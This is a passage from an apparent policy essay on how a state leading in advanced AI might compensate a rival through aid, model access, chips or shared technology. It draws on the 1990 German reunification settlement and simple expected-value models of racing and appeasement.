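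Money is the simplest thing to transfer, but rich countries have a weak record of sending it. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. A promise to give a rival a third of the gains from AI would be harder to keep than that target. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies make binding commitments to give away part of any enormous future profits. They would sign before earning those profits, while the commitment still seems to cost little.

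Access to AI is easier to provide, and often easier to withdraw. The leading state could let the losing state use models over the internet, offer versions one to three generations old, or limit them to narrow tasks such as designing drugs. This access would be worth little if companies would sell the same services anyway, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already spread some consumer AI very widely. The losing state might therefore ask for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that it could run the models on its own machines. Once a copy of the weights had been handed over, nobody could reliably recall it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects that even American allies in a joint AI project might want the weights.

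Beijing would probably value chips most, because looser export controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September 2026. An American government in second place would already have plenty of chips and might care more about a promise about Taiwan.

Sharing computing power can narrow the lead considerably. In the previous section's example, the leading state had 100 units of computing power and could build a decisive system in three months, while the losing state had 20 and needed 15 months. If the leader transferred 20 units, it would need 3.75 months and its rival 7.5, so the lead would shrink from a year to less than four months. The losing state would have less reason to fear permanent defeat. It would also have a much better chance of winning, which Dennis and colleagues warn could draw it back into the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found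 that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Too much help could therefore lead to more accidents.

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, gives a reason for the leading state to share technology rather than only pay money. In their model, the leader shares some discoveries and the state behind it agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. If the leader only paid money, it would have no reason to keep paying once its rival had fallen too far behind to race. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a lasting reason to honour the deal. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a state that is nearly level would rather try to win, and one that is far behind can no longer threaten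 to race. An offer that would work at a gap of six months might therefore fail at three years.

Safety technology may be the easiest kind to share between enemies. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* describes how the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technologies with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, but withheld more complex ones from China in the 1990s. Ding concludes that sharing depends on the technology and how governments transfer it, as well as on their motives. A simple method for keeping AI systems under control might be easy to hand over, but a tool that finds weaknesses in computer networks would be harder, because the recipient could use it to attack as well as to defend.

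### The German settlement of 1990

In 1990 the Soviet Union accepted the loss of East Germany in return for money, limits on the German army and assurances about NATO. The Soviets had about 340,000 soldiers in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. West Germany wanted to absorb the East and keep the united country in NATO. Gorbachev could have prevented this only by using force, which he was unwilling to do, and his government was running out of money.

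West Germany and the Soviet Union haggled over the price until the last moment. In early September Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered 8 billion marks towards keeping the Soviet troops in Germany for a few more years, moving them home and building them housing. Gorbachev said this was far too little. They settled on 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion, together worth more than $9 billion, or well under 1 percent of West Germany's annual output. West Germany had also guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks that summer.

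The two German states, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France signed the final treaty on 12 September. It limited the united German army to 370,000 soldiers, down from more than half a million in the two old armies combined. Germany repeated its promise not to have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Soviet forces would leave by the end of 1994, and no foreign troops or nuclear weapons would replace them in the former East. In July, NATO had declared that it no longer regarded the Soviet bloc as an adversary, which helped Gorbachev defend the deal at home.

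The treaty did not mention NATO's expansion beyond Germany. On 9 February, the American secretary of state, James Baker, had told Gorbachev that NATO would move "not one inch" to the east. Kohl gave a similar assurance the next day. The Americans soon dropped this wording, and historians still dispute what it meant. Shifrinson (2016) accepts that there was no formal deal but shows that American officials repeatedly gave informal assurances, which are a normal part of diplomacy. *NATO Expansion* (2017), a document collection edited by Savranskaya and Blanton, finds such assurances in many records of conversations in 1990 and 1991. BAKS (2018), a paper from the German government's security academy, criticises their reading, noting that it relies mainly on Baker's February talks, which historians already knew about. Mary Sarotte writes in *Foreign Affairs* that Gorbachev never obtained a promise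 to freeze NATO's borders, and that by late February the Americans and Kohl had agreed to offer him German money "and little else".

The last Russian soldiers left Germany in August 1994. At a meeting in Budapest that December, President Boris Yeltsin publicly warned Bill Clinton of a "cold peace" over NATO's plans to expand. The National Security Archive blames the clash on domestic politics in both countries and on Clinton's attempt to expand NATO and befriend Russia at the same time. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Vladimir Putin has often complained that the West broke its word by expanding NATO, including in the months before he invaded Ukraine in 2022. He had other motives for invading, so this grievance explains at most part of the war.

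The verifiable parts of the settlement held up much better than the assurances. Germany paid, and its army is now far below the limit. The ban on foreign troops has mostly avoided controversy, though Russia protested in 2024 when Germany opened a naval headquarters with multinational staff in Rostock, in the former East Germany. The assurances about NATO depended on what Western leaders would want later. Both problems that Patell and Guest describe then arose. Moscow lost its leverage when its troops went home, and Clinton, who had made none of the promises of 1990, succeeded George H. W. Bush as president.

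Since Gorbachev had already rejected force, the deal is weak evidence that compensation can prevent an attack. It did help bring hundreds of thousands of soldiers home peacefully from a country they had occupied for 45 years. But payment can be humiliating. Sarotte's *Perpetuating U.S. Preeminence* quotes the American official Robert Gates, who said the plan was "to bribe the Soviets out". A state losing in AI might accept a joint research fund more easily than an equal payment that its rival's officials called a bribe.

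### Does compensation reward threats?

Critics would call much of this appeasement. If a state receives money or chips because it might attack, it has reason to look dangerous, exaggerate its fears and ask for more. Other countries might then make threats of their own. Patell and Guest raise a related concern about restraint. If the United States could make binding promises about its AI, adversaries might try to coerce it into promises much less reasonable than a promise to respect their sovereignty.

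They reply that restraint is in the leading state's own interest. Even a war it was likely to win could be terrible, so it makes sense to give up the ability to destroy its rival if this makes war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

This reply works better for restraint than for compensation. A leading state that never intended to harm other states loses little by promising not to, whereas giving away money and chips is a real loss and may strengthen the recipient. Suppose the leading state would lose 100 in a war, and a payment of 3 reduces the probability of war by five percentage points. The payment saves an expected 5, so it is worthwhile. But if it encourages a second state, which was never going to attack, to demand the same, the leading state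 pays 6 to save 5.

Both sides of this argument can cite North Korea. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear reactors. The freeze held for about eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Critics conclude that it took the oil and kept cheating. Defenders answer that it produced no plutonium for bombs during the freeze, and that the United States was years late in building the reactors, which it and its partners never finished.

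A leading state could reduce the danger by making its offer before anyone threatened it, and by offering the same terms to every country that accepted the same inspections. It could also pay in instalments and stop if the recipient cheated. But the losing state has no guarantee if the leading state can stop the payments at will, and taking away that power would remove a way to punish cheating. A third party could hold the payments in escrow, which might solve this if both sides trusted it to judge who had broken the deal. Justen suggests small, reversible steps for the same reason. For example, China might halt its most advanced projects without dismantling them, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.

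### Could a comfortable exit encourage a race?

Helping the losing state accept second place might also make the leading state bolder. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat to sabotage a bid for superintelligence as a way to preserve a balance of power. If the losing state drops that threat because it has a comfortable alternative, the leading state has one less reason to hold back.

Suppose the two states would split a benefit of 10 equally if neither raced for dominance. Racing would bring the leading state the other 5 if it succeeded, but would cost it 10 if its rival attacked. If the chance of attack is one-half, racing is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5, so the leading state holds back. A face-saving exit that cut the chance of attack to 10 percent would raise the value of racing to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5.

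A binding guarantee would have a different effect because it would also reduce the prize. If the winner had to give its rival a third of the benefits, winning would bring it an extra 1.67 instead of 5, and racing would be worth only 0.5. With a guaranteed share of 40 percent, racing would be worth slightly less than zero. Exits are therefore most likely to encourage a race when they protect only the losing government's pride, and less likely to do so the more the winner has to give up.

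This holds only if the leading state expects to keep its promise. If it secretly plans to break it, it stands to gain as much as before, and its rival may have become less cautious. A guaranteed share also offers no protection if the leading state loses control of its AI. A losing government that feared such an accident more than domination would have little use for compensation and would still want limits on what its rival could build.
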